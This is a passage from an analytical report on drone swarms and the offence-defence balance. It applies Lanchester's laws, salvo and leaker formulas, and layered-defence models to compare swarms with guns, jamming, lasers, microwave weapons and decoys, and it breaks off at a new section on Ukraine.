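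Finally, a swarm can reassign roles after losses. Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, measured how much this helps in a simulated search by 4 to 20 underwater vehicles, some of which were lost at random to failures or a threat. Each vehicle searched its own strip, and when one was lost, so was any data it had not passed to a neighbour. In one example without communication, the group covered only 66% of the area. When vehicles communicated, the survivors kept data from lost vehicles and rearranged the search to fill the gaps.

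Other things being equal, a group without communication needed roughly ten times as many vehicles as a group with it to cover 80% of the area, and about three times as many to cover 20%. Even limited communication helped a lot, since the vehicles exchanged data only when they passed within a few metres of each other. But the simulation assumed that news of a loss reached the whole group instantly, which somewhat overstates the practical benefit of communication.

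### Local rules and task auctions

A swarm does not need a leader. Each drone can follow local rules, reacting only to what is near it, much as a starling in a flock follows its neighbours. Clark and colleagues simulated a battle in which every drone stayed fairly close to its neighbours without crowding them. The attackers headed for a valuable target, and the defenders headed for the attackers. The attackers also had a rule to keep away from defenders.

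With 40 identical drones on each side, the attackers spread out and flew around the defenders, who then had to chase them from behind. The attackers destroyed every defender and then the target. No single rule told the group to go around the defenders on both sides, but the rules together produced that behaviour. The result is weak evidence that attack is easier, because the defenders had a poor tactic. They flew towards the middle of the attacking group, much as the radar in DARPA's story kept pointing at the middle of four aircraft after they had split up.

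In a task auction, drones in effect bid for jobs, and each job goes to the drone that can do it with the least effort. The bid might simply be the drone's distance from the target. Clark and colleagues used a version of this for defenders chasing attackers that had scattered. The software ranked the attackers by how far they had travelled, assigned the nearest free defender to each in turn, and repeated this as both sides moved.

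Real flights provide some evidence that this works. In the Service Academies Swarm Challenge, teams from US military academies each flew up to 25 drones against one another with simulated weapons. Drones did better when software gave each of them a different target than when each chased the nearest enemy.

### When communication fails

An auction works only if the drones can communicate well, or if each has a complete picture of the battle and can work out the same assignments independently. When messages stop getting through, two drones may pursue the same target while no drone takes over from one that has crashed. The drones can still follow their last assignments, but they are then a salvo and no longer coordinate with each other.

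Swarms that follow local rules survive jamming better, because the drones may be able to keep together by sight, as Russia's V2U drones apparently do. A jammed swarm is less efficient but still dangerous, because the defenders still have to deal with every drone that arrives.

### Lanchester's square law

The best-known model of numbers in combat comes from Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who published it during the First World War. (M. Osipov reached similar results independently in Russia.) Let A and B be the number of machines each side still has. Each of A's machines destroys α enemies a minute, and each of B's destroys β. If everyone can see and shoot at the enemy, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting:

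dA/dt = −βB

dB/dt = −αA

Dividing the first equation by the second gives dA/dB = βB/αA, or αA dA = βB dB. Integrating shows that αA² − βB² stays constant throughout the battle. If αA² is larger than βB² at the start, B's side runs out of machines first. A side's fighting strength is therefore the lethality of each machine multiplied by the square of their number.

A larger force has two advantages: it fires more shots, and it spreads the enemy's shots over more targets. If 20 drones fight 10 identical ones, the larger side destroys all 10 and has about 17 left (√(20² − 10²)).

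### RAND's 300 aircraft against 950

In the RAND report on AI and future warfare, Burdette and colleagues used the square law to compare quantity with quality. According to ScienceBlog, they imagined a battle between 300 advanced autonomous fighters and 950 simpler aircraft, with each advanced fighter nine times as lethal. The advanced force has a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000, while the simpler force has 950² = 902,500. The simpler force wins with about 304 aircraft left (√92,500).

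The equations leave out luck, so ScienceBlog's claim that the cheaper swarm wins "every time" is true only within them. The two forces would be equal at 900 simple aircraft, so a swarm of 950 has a margin of only about 6%. A small error in the estimate of lethality could reverse the result.

The ninefold figure comes from the Second World War, when Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang. Three times as many Mustangs would therefore have been enough to match it. RAND suggests that nine to one is probably about the largest advantage in quality one side could have over a sophisticated opponent, but one pair of aircraft is weak evidence for that. The Americans also did not have to beat the jets as the model describes, because they destroyed many of them during take-off and landing, when the jets were slow. If a future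 fighter were 16 times as lethal, the simple force would need four times as many aircraft, or 1,200.

### What the larger force would cost

RAND also thinks AI could let a side field a larger force for less money. In the past, a side that chose numbers over quality usually had to spend more in total. China's crewed J-20 costs an estimated 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental American XQ-58 Valkyrie would. The robotic fighter needs no ejection seat, life support or pilot training, and an air force could store it for years like a missile.

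At that price ratio, 950 robotic fighters would cost as much as 202 J-20s, or about a third less than a fleet of 300 J-20s. This does not show that the robots would win, because nobody has established whether a J-20 is nine times as lethal as a Valkyrie. But under the square law, an aircraft that costs 4.7 times as much has to be 4.7², or about 22, times as lethal to be worth its price.

Another estimate favours the cheap aircraft even more. CSIS's *Updating Augustine’s Law* quotes Frank Kendall, then US Air Force secretary, as expecting an uncrewed combat aircraft to cost $25–30 million, roughly a tenth of an early estimate for a new crewed fighter. To match ten uncrewed aircraft, the crewed fighter would have to be 100 times as lethal as each one. These are purchase prices, though, and a cheap aircraft with a short range may need bases or tankers that an expensive one does not.

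### When quality wins

The square law assumes that all 950 aircraft can fight at once. If they can only meet the enemy one at a time, perhaps because they arrive in a thin stream, Lanchester's linear law applies, and strength is lethality multiplied by numbers. The advanced force then has a strength of 9 × 300 = 2,700 against 950, and wins. Each advanced fighter destroys nine enemies on average before it is lost, so the advanced force loses about 106 fighters in destroying all 950 and has 194 left.

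This would also happen if each advanced fighter killed nine aircraft for every one lost, which is how ScienceBlog describes RAND's example. In the square-law battle, the advanced force destroys 646 aircraft and loses all 300 of its own, a little over two for one. Its aircraft are nine times as lethal, but their kill ratio is lower than nine to one because the larger side has more aircraft shooting back.

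Even splitting the simple force in half would change the winner.

| How the 950 simple aircraft fight | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 9 × 300² is less than 950² | Simple force wins with about 304 left |
| In two waves of 475 | 9 × 300² is more than 475² + 475² | Advanced force wins with about 200 left |
| One at a time | 9 × 300 is more than 950 | Advanced force wins with about 194 left |

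Under Lanchester's square law, a force's strength grows with the square of the number of units fighting at once. Coordination can therefore be worth more than hundreds of extra aircraft, because a swarm that arrives together can beat a force that would defeat the same drones if they came in two waves.

The linear law also applies when targets are hidden and each side fires into an area where it thinks the enemy is. A larger force fires more shots, but it also gives the enemy more to hit by chance. Losses on both sides then depend on A × B:

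dA/dt = −βAB

dB/dt = −αAB

Dividing these equations cancels A × B, which leaves αA − βB constant. Numbers count only once.

*The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) matches the linear law to ancient hand-to-hand combat and to modern indirect fire, such as artillery shelling an area. It matches the square law to direct fire at visible targets. Drones that shoot at each other in open sky should be closer to the square law. An interceptor drone that destroys itself to stop an attacker can kill at most one, so a fight between one-way drones and such interceptors should be closer to the linear law. Hiding and decoys also move a battle closer to the linear law.

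Clark and colleagues simulated a battle in which the results fell between the two laws. If the attackers fire four times as fast, the defenders need about 2.3 times as many drones to stop them, compared with 2 times under the square law and 4 times under the linear law. (The number of defenders needed grew with the ratio of the two sides' rates of fire to the power of 0.6.) If the same rule held for RAND's example, the simple force would need about 1,120 aircraft, so even this small departure from the square law would make it lose with 950. This extrapolates well beyond the conditions they tested, and they stress that their result is not a universal law.

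Adding more defenders also did little to make up for weapons with too short a range. The attackers tried to stay away from the defenders, so defenders with such weapons rarely got close enough to use them. Below a certain weapon range, the attacking swarm became 10 to 100 times harder to stop.

### Interceptors and leakers

One-way attack drones usually try to get past the defenders without fighting them. The important number is then how many leakers there are, meaning attacking weapons that get past the defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a formula from a textbook by Alan Washburn and Moshe Kress for missiles attacking a ship:

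Expected hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

A is the number of attacking missiles and D is the number of interceptors. The defender divides the interceptors evenly among the missiles, so D/A is the number of interceptors per missile. P is the chance that one interceptor destroys the missile it is aimed at. Q is the chance that a missile hits the ship if nothing stops it.

If P is 0.7, each missile has a 30% chance of surviving one interceptor and a 9% chance of surviving two. With one interceptor per attacker and Q equal to 1, an attack by 10 missiles produces 3 hits on average, and an attack by 100 produces 30. In the second case the defender has ten times as many interceptors and stops the same share of missiles, but the ship can't withstand ten times as many hits.

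To keep the average at about 3 hits against 100 missiles, the defender needs three interceptors per missile, or 300 in total. An attack ten times larger therefore requires thirty times as many interceptors. If the ship has only 10 interceptors, it destroys about 7 missiles and the other 93 get through, which is the simplest form of saturation.

The formula somewhat underestimates the defender because it assumes that the defender fires all its interceptors in a single round. With enough time, the defender could fire one at each missile, see which survived and fire again only at those. Against 100 missiles, that would take about 100 interceptors in the first round, 30 in the second and 9 in the third. About 3 missiles would still hit on average, but the defender would use about 139 interceptors instead of 300. Attackers that arrive together from several directions leave less time for this,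 which is another reason for a swarm to coordinate.

The average number of hits can also be misleading. If each of 10 interceptors has an independent 70% chance of stopping its missile, there is only about a 3% chance that all 10 missiles are stopped. If the interceptors instead share software that has a 70% chance of recognising this type of missile, they all succeed or all fail, so the ship takes no hits 70% of the time and ten hits 30% of the time. The average is 3 hits in both cases, but shared software makes the ship much more likely to escape untouched and also much more likely to sink.

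### Hughes's salvo model

Lanchester's equations describe a steady exchange of fire, which suits guns better than missiles. As Armstrong (2005), in *A stochastic salvo model for naval surface combat*, explains, warships came to rely less on guns and more on guided missiles, such as the Exocets that hit British ships in the Falklands in 1982. Hughes (1995), in *A salvo model of warships in missile combat*, therefore treated a naval battle as a series of separate salvos. For each salvo, the calculation is:

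Ships lost = (accurate missiles fired − missiles intercepted) ÷ hits needed to disable one ship

The result cannot be less than zero or more than the number of ships present. In a full battle, both fleets fire at each other, so the same calculation applies in both directions.

As an illustration, take three ships that can each intercept eight missiles and survive one hit but not two. Together they can stop 24.

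| Missiles fired | Missiles that get through | Ships lost |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 0 |
| 26 | 2 | 1 |
| 28 | 4 | 2 |
| 30 | 6 | 3 |

Firing 24 missiles achieves nothing, but firing 30 disables the whole group. Under the textbook formula, some missiles get through no matter how few are fired. Real defences probably fall between the two, letting a few missiles through at first and many more once the crews or launchers cannot keep up.

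The sharp threshold helps explain why larger salvos are attractive, but it also makes predictions sensitive to the assumed numbers. If each ship could intercept ten missiles instead of eight, the attack with 30 missiles would fail completely. Hughes warned that results were "very parameter dependent" (quoted in Armstrong, 2004, *Effects of lethality on naval combat models*). He thought they varied so much from case to case that detailed simulations would mean little until researchers understood the general pattern.

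A later version of the model includes chance. Armstrong compared it with a more detailed simulation in 486 scenarios and found that it generally did very well, even in small battles. It was less accurate when the missiles tended to succeed or fail together. Drones that run the same software may well succeed or fail together, so this is a significant weakness for studying swarms.

### Eight drones against a destroyer

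*UAV swarm attack* (Pham, Dickerson and colleagues, 2012), a project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, simulated an attack by eight explosive drones on an American destroyer. Across 500 runs of the model, nearly half the drones hit the ship. The project then tested ways to improve the defences.

| Defences | Average hits from eight drones | Cost for 62 destroyers over 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| Existing | 3.82 | Baseline |
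| More close-in guns | 2.50 | $816 million |
| More guns and better jamming | 1.56 | $1,844 million |
| More guns, better jamming and decoys | 1.12 | $2,862 million |

Better weapons helped more than better sensors, which suggests the ship had more trouble destroying the drones than finding them. Each improvement bought less protection than the one before. The guns prevented 1.32 hits for $816 million, while the decoys prevented 0.44 for about another $1 billion. Even with all three improvements, at least one drone got through on average.

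The results are too old to show reliably how a present-day destroyer would fare. The jamming was meant for remote-controlled drones and the decoys for the radar-seeking Harpy. Both could fail against a drone that recognises a ship with its own camera, though newer defences might also stop more drones than the simulated defences did. The costs are also of little use for judging the offence-defence balance, since they cover a whole fleet for 12 years and the attack was on one ship.

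### What the models leave out

Lanchester's equations leave out terrain, weather, surprise, fear, supply and reinforcements. They also leave out retreat, although most armies stop fighting long before they lose their last soldier. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* notes that simulations of historical battles have diverged from what happened. The equations are more useful for showing why concentration matters than for predicting who will win.

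More detailed models can go wrong in less obvious ways. Walton, Kaminer and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control*, studied defenders that protect a valuable target partly by driving attackers away, as a sheepdog herds sheep. A common shortcut is to calculate each defender's chance of surviving but simulate the defender at full strength regardless. With this shortcut, the software planned routes in which defenders that had almost certainly been destroyed kept driving attackers away, which Walton and colleagues call "ghost herding".

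The shortcut made the defence look much better than it was and seem to need fewer defenders. When Walton and colleagues made a defender's influence fade as its chance of survival fell, the results were much closer to those of simulations that removed destroyed drones. A planner who relied on the shortcut could send too few defenders and discover the mistake only in battle.

In all these models, the quality of each weapon is also fixed. In a real war, P may fall from 0.7 in the first month to 0.4 in the third because the attackers have changed their drones, or rise because the defenders have learned. Interception rates and prices from recent wars are therefore a better guide to current weapons than the numbers chosen here.

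### Numbers on the defender's side

Lanchester's equations apply in the same way to attackers and defenders. If the 300 advanced fighters are invading and the 950 simple aircraft are defending, the calculation shows the defence winning. RAND's example compares quantity with quality. If attackers can't bring more machines to the battle than defenders can, the example doesn't support the claim that swarms favour attack.

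In Hughes's model, adding ships also strengthens the defence. With six ships instead of the three in the earlier example, the defender can intercept 48 missiles, so the attack with 30 does no damage. RAND researchers Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) argue in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* that large numbers of cheap drones could help the United States deter or defeat a major power that has larger forces. In a war over Taiwan, for example, many of those drones would be defending the island.

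Coordination also helps defenders. When Clark and colleagues used software to plan the best routes for ten defenders chasing scattered attackers, only five had to leave base. Their early results suggest that eight times as many attackers might require only about twice as many defenders with well-planned routes, compared with about four times as many under the simpler auction. But the attackers flew in straight lines and never shot back, and the planning might be too slow for a real battle.

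The attacker's main advantage in numbers comes from choosing where to fight. Suppose a country has 900 interceptor drones spread evenly over nine cities, and an enemy sends 300 equally good drones against one of them. The defender has three times as many drones in total but is outnumbered three to one at that city. Under the square law, the attackers there are nine times as strong. The defender could reverse this by moving interceptors from the other cities, but only if they arrive before the attack is over.

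## Can defences keep pace as swarms grow?

In the example of the nine cities, the attacker sent 300 drones against a city with 100 interceptors. If both countries built ten times as many, the attacker could send 3,000 drones against 1,000 interceptors, keeping its three-to-one advantage. But if only 300 drones could usefully attack a city at a time, because more would get in each other's way, the 1,000 interceptors would outnumber them by more than three to one.

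In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of invasions and cyberattacks, growth on both sides favours attack at first and defence later. Drone warfare will follow the same pattern only if defenders can eventually cover every weak point.

### Ten points on a front

Both models use a contest success function:

Expected success = F(A, D)

A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's, and both can be measured in dollars, soldiers or drones. Success can be anything measurable, such as land captured or hits on a ship. To find the effect of growth in both investments, one raises A and D in the same ratio and checks whether the attacker does better or worse.

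In the invasion model, success is the size of the force that gets past the defender's line. The line has N points. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly and has D/N at each point. Attackers need B times as many troops as the defenders at a point to break through there. They can put at most M at any one point, because a denser force would get in its own way and make an easy target for artillery. Their best plan is to fill one point to the maximum, then the next, until they run out of troops. The force that gets through at each full point is:

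M − B × D/N

If the result is negative, nothing gets through.

Suppose a defender must cover 10 points, an attacker needs a 2:1 advantage, and at most 1 unit fits at a point. If each side has 1 unit, the defender has 0.1 at each point. The attacker sends its whole unit to one point, loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through.

| Units on each side | Defenders at each point | Gets through at each point attacked | Total that gets through | Attackers needed to get 1 unit through |
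|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | No number is enough |

At first, growth lets the attackers hit more thinly held points at full strength, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call gap exploitation. Later the defender has enough troops to hold every point well, which they call defensive saturation. (This is almost the opposite of an attacker saturating a defence with targets.) With 5 units, the defender has enough troops at each point to destroy even the largest attacking force that fits there.

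The last column applies the same formula to the offence-defence balance. When the defender has 1 unit, the attacker needs 1.4 to get a full unit through. When the defender has 2 or 3, the attacker needs slightly fewer than the defender has, so offence dominates. When the defender has 5, no attacking army is large enough. Whether the same weapons favour attack or defence can therefore depend on the size of the forces.

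Setting the formula to zero gives the force the defender needs to close every gap, which is N × M ÷ B, or 5 units here. Better coordination might let attackers pack twice as many machines into one place, which would raise the requirement to 10 units. A country with more places to defend would also need a larger force. But if there is any limit to how many attackers fit in one place, a large enough defence can close the gaps.

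The idea dates back to at least 1960, when the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart argued that larger forces could help the defender, because a thin line has gaps. In 1991, Stephen Biddle and colleagues built a much more detailed model, with several dozen parameters, that produced the same rise and fall. Garfinkel and Dafoe also mention the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany went around in 1940. Cost seems to have been a significant reason France did not extend them along the Belgian border, so a richer France might have left no gap.

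Their other example is the Normandy landings of 1944. Allied deception made the Germans spread their troops across many possible landing sites. The Allies were also close to the limit on how many troops they could concentrate in one place, and Sword Beach was congested. With much larger forces on both sides, the Germans might have defended every likely site comfortably. These examples make the mechanism believable but do not test it, since nobody can fight the battles again with larger armies.

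The model leaves out reinforcements and treats every point as equally easy to defend. Garfinkel and Dafoe relaxed these and other assumptions, and found that reasonable changes did not undermine the basic mechanism.

### Are defending drones more like soldiers or missiles?

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern:

- An attack fails, or nearly fails, wherever the defender has put as much as it usefully can.
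- With enough investment, the defender can do this everywhere.
- With less investment, the attacker can probably find somewhere it is much stronger.
- The whole attack fails if it fails everywhere, and achieves something if it succeeds anywhere.

Missile defence seems to fail the second condition. Here the "points" are the paths that missiles can take to a ship. As in the earlier missile formula, hits keep rising even if interceptors multiply as fast as missiles. To close every path, the defender would need virtually a wall of interceptors around the ship. They would interfere with one another, and no ship could store or launch enough of them, so growth would keep favouring the attacker.

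Defending drones might do better than missiles because they can hover near a target, coordinate their positions and engage several attackers in turn. A drone could also try again after a miss, while a missile that misses is usually wasted. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that defensive saturation with drones is "plausible but far from certain".

Today's interceptor drones mostly lack these advantages. Many destroy themselves when they hit an attacker, and hovering uses a lot of energy. If a drone can fly for 30 minutes and needs an hour to recharge, keeping 100 in the air takes 300 drones. Launching them only on warning would be cheaper, but the defence would then depend on detecting the attack early enough.

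Garfinkel and Dafoe also note that their result matters less if defenders rely mostly on guns or on weapons that affect a whole area. The cost of stopping a larger swarm depends heavily on the weapon.

| Defence | What limits it during an attack | What a larger swarm requires |
|---|---|---|
| Guns | Ammunition and time to aim | More guns |
| Jamming | Drones that need no outside signal | Little more, if it works at all |
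| Interceptor drones | The number ready to launch | At least one more per extra attacker |
| Lasers | Seconds spent on each drone, and weather | More lasers, but no ammunition |
| High-power microwaves | Short range | Little more, if the drones fly close together |
| Decoys | Drones that recognise them | More decoys, to waste the same number of drones per real target |
| Shelter | Repeated hits, and things that cannot be covered | Little more, until the shelter breaks |

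### Guns, jamming and interceptor drones

Guns fire cheap ammunition but run out of it quickly. The Russian Pantsir S-1 can fire up to 750 rounds before reloading, at 2,500 a minute (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022, *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*). At that rate, it would run out after 18 seconds of continuous fire. Each gun in Germany's Skyshield system holds 228 shells, which burst in front of the target and release a cloud of tungsten pellets. If a gun needed 20 shells for each drone, it could stop 11 before reloading. The ammunition capacities and firing rate are specifications, not combat results, and the number of shells needed per drone matters more than the rate of fire.

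A jammer can affect every drone in range that depends on the same radio signal, so it works well against large numbers of drones but badly against autonomous ones. In *A View from CT Foxhole* (Morrow and Rassler, 2026), Brigadier General Matthew Ross, who leads the US military's counter-drone task force, said that drones had changed most over five years in their numbers and in their ability to operate in contested environments. In Ukraine, terminal guidance software has greatly raised hit rates, which roughly indicates how much protection jamming can lose, although part of the rise comes from the software correcting pilots' mistakes.

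Interceptor drones work whether or not the attacker uses a radio link, but the defender needs more of them as the number of attackers grows. If the defender sent them in rounds, as in the earlier missile example, it would need about 1,400 interceptors to stop nearly all of 1,000 attacking drones. That may be affordable if interceptors are as cheap as the attackers, but they also have to be close enough to reach them.

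The missile-defence analyst Tom Karako told DefenseScoop (2026) that two interceptor systems, Coyote and Merops, had probably destroyed most of the drones that US forces stopped in the Middle East that spring. The military would not say how many drones it had shot down, so their success rate is unknown. Ukraine, which uses interceptor drones on a large scale, provides better evidence.

### Lasers

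A laser burns through part of a drone and runs on electricity, so it has no ammunition to run out of. But it can only hit one drone at a time. If each takes five seconds, one laser can stop nine drones in the 45 seconds that the fast drone in the earlier example took to arrive, and two lasers can stop 18. A swarm that arrives all at once can therefore overwhelm lasers.

Results so far are modest. Scoles reports in *The Pentagon is testing lasers and microwaves to stop drone swarms* that in June 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, used a laser called LOCUST to defeat one drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Philip Perconti, a former chief scientist of the US Army who now works for a company that has fitted LOCUST to an armoured vehicle, told Scoles that lasers had historically been sensitive to operating conditions. Engineers have to make the optics and power supply tough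 enough for a vehicle, and the laser must track small targets that may be moving sideways.

Lasers have also hit the wrong things. In February 2026, US border officials near Fort Bliss, Texas, fired a LOCUST laser at what may have been a party balloon. They had not coordinated with the aviation authorities, who closed the airspace around El Paso's airport. Two weeks later, the military used a laser to shoot down one of the border agency's own drones. Better AI might have prevented these failures of identification and coordination, but a better laser would not have.

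The usual argument for lasers is that each shot costs very little. One American official, quoted in the U.S. Army's *Army lasers blast drones, proving directed-energy weapons are future*, compared them with firing a $2 million missile at a cheap drone. Ross doubts that cost per shot is a sufficient measure. He gave reporters the example of a system that costs $6 million to buy (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases*). If such a system destroys 10 drones in its lifetime, the purchase price is $600,000 per drone destroyed, before running costs. If it destroys 1,000, the price falls to $6,000 per drone. Lasers are therefore better value against larger attacks, provided the attacks come where the lasers are.

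Few forces have lasers in large numbers yet. In March 2026 the Pentagon wanted to field them at scale within 36 months, as Keller reported in *The Pentagon wants to field laser weapons at scale within 3 years* (2026). The war with Iran strengthened the case for putting them on ships, but equipping the whole US fleet may take longer than the Navy expected, according to Keller's *The US Navy is full speed ahead on building a laser fleet* (2026). A Pentagon official quoted in Aviation Week's *Directed Energy Proven, Ready To Scale, Pentagon Official Says* said in September that the technology was ready and the services only needed to buy it. The following month the Pentagon was still choosing three lasers and a microwave weapon for a year-long pilot at US bases, partly to find out what the weapons cost to operate and maintain.

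### High-power microwaves

High-power microwaves disrupt a drone's electronics, and a single beam can hit many drones at once. At the White Sands demonstration, a US Army prototype based on Leonidas, a weapon made by the company Epirus, brought down all 12 drones in a swarm. This is the best recent result against a group, but it was a demonstration for a visiting minister, not a surprise attack. Epirus says Leonidas brought down 49 drones at once in a 2025 demonstration.

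Britain reported a similar success in April 2025. The government said its radio-wave weapon hit several drones at the same time, with almost immediate effect (Ruitenberg, 2025, *In first, British Army uses radio-wave weapon to knock out drone swarm*). It put the cost at about 10p a shot and the range at up to 1 km. Lockheed Martin has put a microwave weapon on a reusable aircraft that flies out to meet the swarm. The company says the system can stop up to 50 drones in one mission (Tyson, 2026, *Lockheed Martin unveils counter-drone system*).

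Microwave weapons could remove much of the benefit of arriving together. A gun crew struggles to stop twelve drones that arrive at once, but a microwave beam may stop them more easily than twelve that arrive from different directions. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this would lower M, the number of attackers that can usefully concentrate in one place, so the defender would need fewer forces to close every gap.

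The main drawback is range. A beam spreads as it travels, so at twice the distance it delivers only about a quarter of the power to each drone. A Shahed flying at 185 km/h crosses 1 km in about 19 seconds, and one that loses its electronics late in a dive may still hit the target. Attackers can also shield their drones' electronics, though this adds weight and expense. A weapon with a range of 1 km protects only a single site, such as a base or a power station, so the defender needs one at each place it wants to protect.

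### Decoys and shelter

A decoy wastes a drone that would otherwise have hit something valuable. With three convincing decoys for each real target, about three-quarters of the drones would be wasted. If the swarm doubled, twice as many drones would be left for real targets, unless the defender added more decoys. Decoys helped a little in the 2012 destroyer simulation, but few results have been published since, partly because armies don't want to tell the enemy which decoys worked. An AGI would probably recognise more decoys, and a drone that identified one could alert the rest of the swarm.

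The protection that shelter gives depends less on the number of attackers. Calcara and colleagues point out that the more explosives a cheap drone carries, the less far it can fly. They suggest that strengthening the most important parts of an air-defence network, and putting short-range weapons beside them, could keep a saturation attack from having much military effect.

In June 2025 Ukraine attacked bombers parked in the open at several Russian air bases, using drones it had smuggled into the country by lorry. Strong hangars would probably have saved many of the aircraft. But a country can't easily put a refinery or a large power station under concrete, and a ship has to carry its protection with it. A swarm can also break a shelter by hitting the same spot repeatedly.

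### Do large drones get through?

Calcara and colleagues tested the popular belief that drones make attack easier. They compared large armed drones with modern integrated air defences, which link many radars, guns, missiles and aircraft. They found that small size, low flight and slow speed did not reliably get drones past these defences.

Smaller drones tend to reflect less radar energy, but the distance at which radar can detect them falls more slowly, because the signal weakens on the way to the target and again on the way back. If a drone reflects half as much energy, radar still detects it at about 85% of the original distance. A 99% reduction in reflected energy shortens the distance by only about two-thirds.

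Flying low helps more. A radar on the ground can detect an aircraft at an altitude of 10 km from more than 400 km away, but an aircraft at 200 metres from only about 80 km. A Reaper, a large American drone that cruises at about 300 km/h, would still need 14 minutes to fly from that distance to within 10 km of its target, roughly the range of its missiles. Radars on aircraft, hills or masts give even more warning, and flying low brings the drone within reach of guns. A radar can filter out a slow drone as if it were a bird, but operators can change the filter.

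Several wars fit this account. In Libya in 2019, one side flew Chinese-made drones fairly freely until its opponents got better missiles and radars from Turkey and soon shot the drones down. Early in the 2022 invasion, Russia destroyed eight or nine of the roughly 20 Turkish TB2 drones that Ukraine was thought to have. Calcara and colleagues attribute the success of Azerbaijan's TB2s against Armenia in 2020 largely to obsolete Armenian defences and Turkish jamming.

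That explanation is reasonable, but it makes the conclusion less useful. If drones fail only against good defences, and many countries have poor ones, drones may still win many real wars. Even a well-equipped country can leave a gap in its defences. Saudi Arabia had Patriot missiles when drones and missiles hit its oil facilities in 2019, but its ground radars were reportedly pointing in one direction.

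The study's biggest limitation is that it covers only drones heavier than 600 kg. Calcara and colleagues left out mini- and microdrones because of their short range and small payload, but the limit also excludes the Shahed, which weighs about 200 kg and can fly more than 1,000 km. They also did not study drones used as decoys, as jammers or to home in on radars. The study is therefore good evidence that a Reaper cannot slip through a modern defence, but weak evidence about swarms of cheap one-way attack drones.

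Calcara and colleagues write that large numbers of drones might eventually saturate defences and favour attack, but that most forecasts include improvements in drones and not in defences. The same advances in computing that improve drones also let radars track more targets and let defenders control scattered weapons remotely. Calcara and colleagues also imagine an aerial minefield, in which autonomous defenders share data and fly into the attackers' path. This is similar to the hovering defence in Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument.

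### Would defenders simply spend more?

Some people argue that the balance between attack and defence partly corrects itself, because defenders spend more when more is at stake. Suppose $1 million worth of drones could sink a $2 billion destroyer. The navy would add microwave weapons, keep its ships farther from the coast or replace them with cheaper ones, whichever cost least, rather than keep losing destroyers. The price of a destroyer is therefore an upper limit on what the new threat costs the navy per ship, and the real cost may be much lower.

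The US counter-drone task force committed $100 million to protecting stadiums and fan zones in 11 cities during the 2026 World Cup, according to Joint Base San Antonio. That is about $9 million per city, far more than a few armed drones would cost.

The example also shows why the argument doesn't settle the question. The offence-defence balance compares costs, so if defenders must spend nine times as much as attackers to stay safe, the balance favours attack even if every attack fails. Attackers may also spend more on a target that is valuable to its owner, because it is often worth more to destroy. And the argument works best for expensive targets, since a navy will pay millions to protect a destroyer but an army won't pay that much for each lorry.

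Spending also takes time to work. A defender that decides today to buy lasers and shelters might wait three years for them. If an AGI let an attacker improve its drones in weeks, the defender could be vulnerable for most of that time. Software improvements to the defence would arrive much sooner, so the delay depends on how much of the defence is hardware.

### Lohn's model of layered defence

Models of cyberattacks are more hopeful for defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe's cyber model has the same rise and fall as their invasion model. If a program has 10 flaws and each side finds 5 at random, the attacker will, on average, find 2.5 that the defender has missed. If both find all 10, the attacker has none left to exploit.

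Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, asks what happens if AI allows enormous numbers of attacks that are all different. Suppose an attack must get through n layers of defence, and each layer fails with probability p. The chance that a single attack succeeds is pⁿ, and the chance that at least one of N independent attacks succeeds is:

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N

When L is small, this is roughly N × pⁿ, so each new layer multiplies the number of attacks the defender can withstand by 1/p.

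In Lohn's example, ten layers that each fail 43% of the time keep the risk that any of five attacks gets through at about 0.1%. By the same formula, 25 such layers would keep the risk at about that level against a million attacks, so the defender needs 2.5 times as many layers to withstand 200,000 times as many attacks.

The defence can hold even if attackers learn from their failures. Lohn imagines 100,000 attackers facing 15 layers. Each layer takes an attacker about 20 attempts to break and then stays broken for that attacker, but the defender has a 5% chance of detecting each attempt. The chance that any attacker gets through is still below 5%, because most are caught long before they have broken every layer. Doubling the layers would reduce that chance to around one in 100 million.

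Lohn's model assumes that a layer of defence is as likely to stop the millionth attack as the first, but in a swarm attack, guns can run out of ammunition and defenders can run out of interceptors. Suppose a city has three layers of interceptors that each stop 70% of the drones they engage.

| Attacking drones | Leakers if the layers have no limit | Leakers if each layer can engage only 100 drones |
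|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 3 | About 3 |
| 1,000 | 27 | 790 |

If there were no limit on how many drones each layer could stop, ten times as many drones would mean ten times as many getting through, and one or two more layers would bring the number back down. But if each layer can stop only 70, adding another reduces the number getting through only from 790 to 720.

The layers of a defence also may not fail independently. Layers that use the same radar may all fail when the radar does, and drones that run the same software may all get past a layer that fails against one of them. Physical layers also cost more to add than software ones, because an army has to build and staff every gun, while a company can install one program on thousands of computers. Lohn's result should apply best to defences that don't run out, such as microwaves, strong shelters and jamming where it still works. Combining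 these defences and saving interceptors for the drones that get past them would have a better chance of keeping up with a growing swarm than using interceptors alone.

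## What do the drone wars show about attack and defence?

Recent wars suggest that drones have made targets easier to destroy and territory harder to capture. Most of the evidence comes from Ukraine, where two armies with fairly similar drones have fought for years. On the ground, drones mostly help the side holding its position. In the air, the advantage has shifted between attack and defence several times since early 2025.

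### The kill zone

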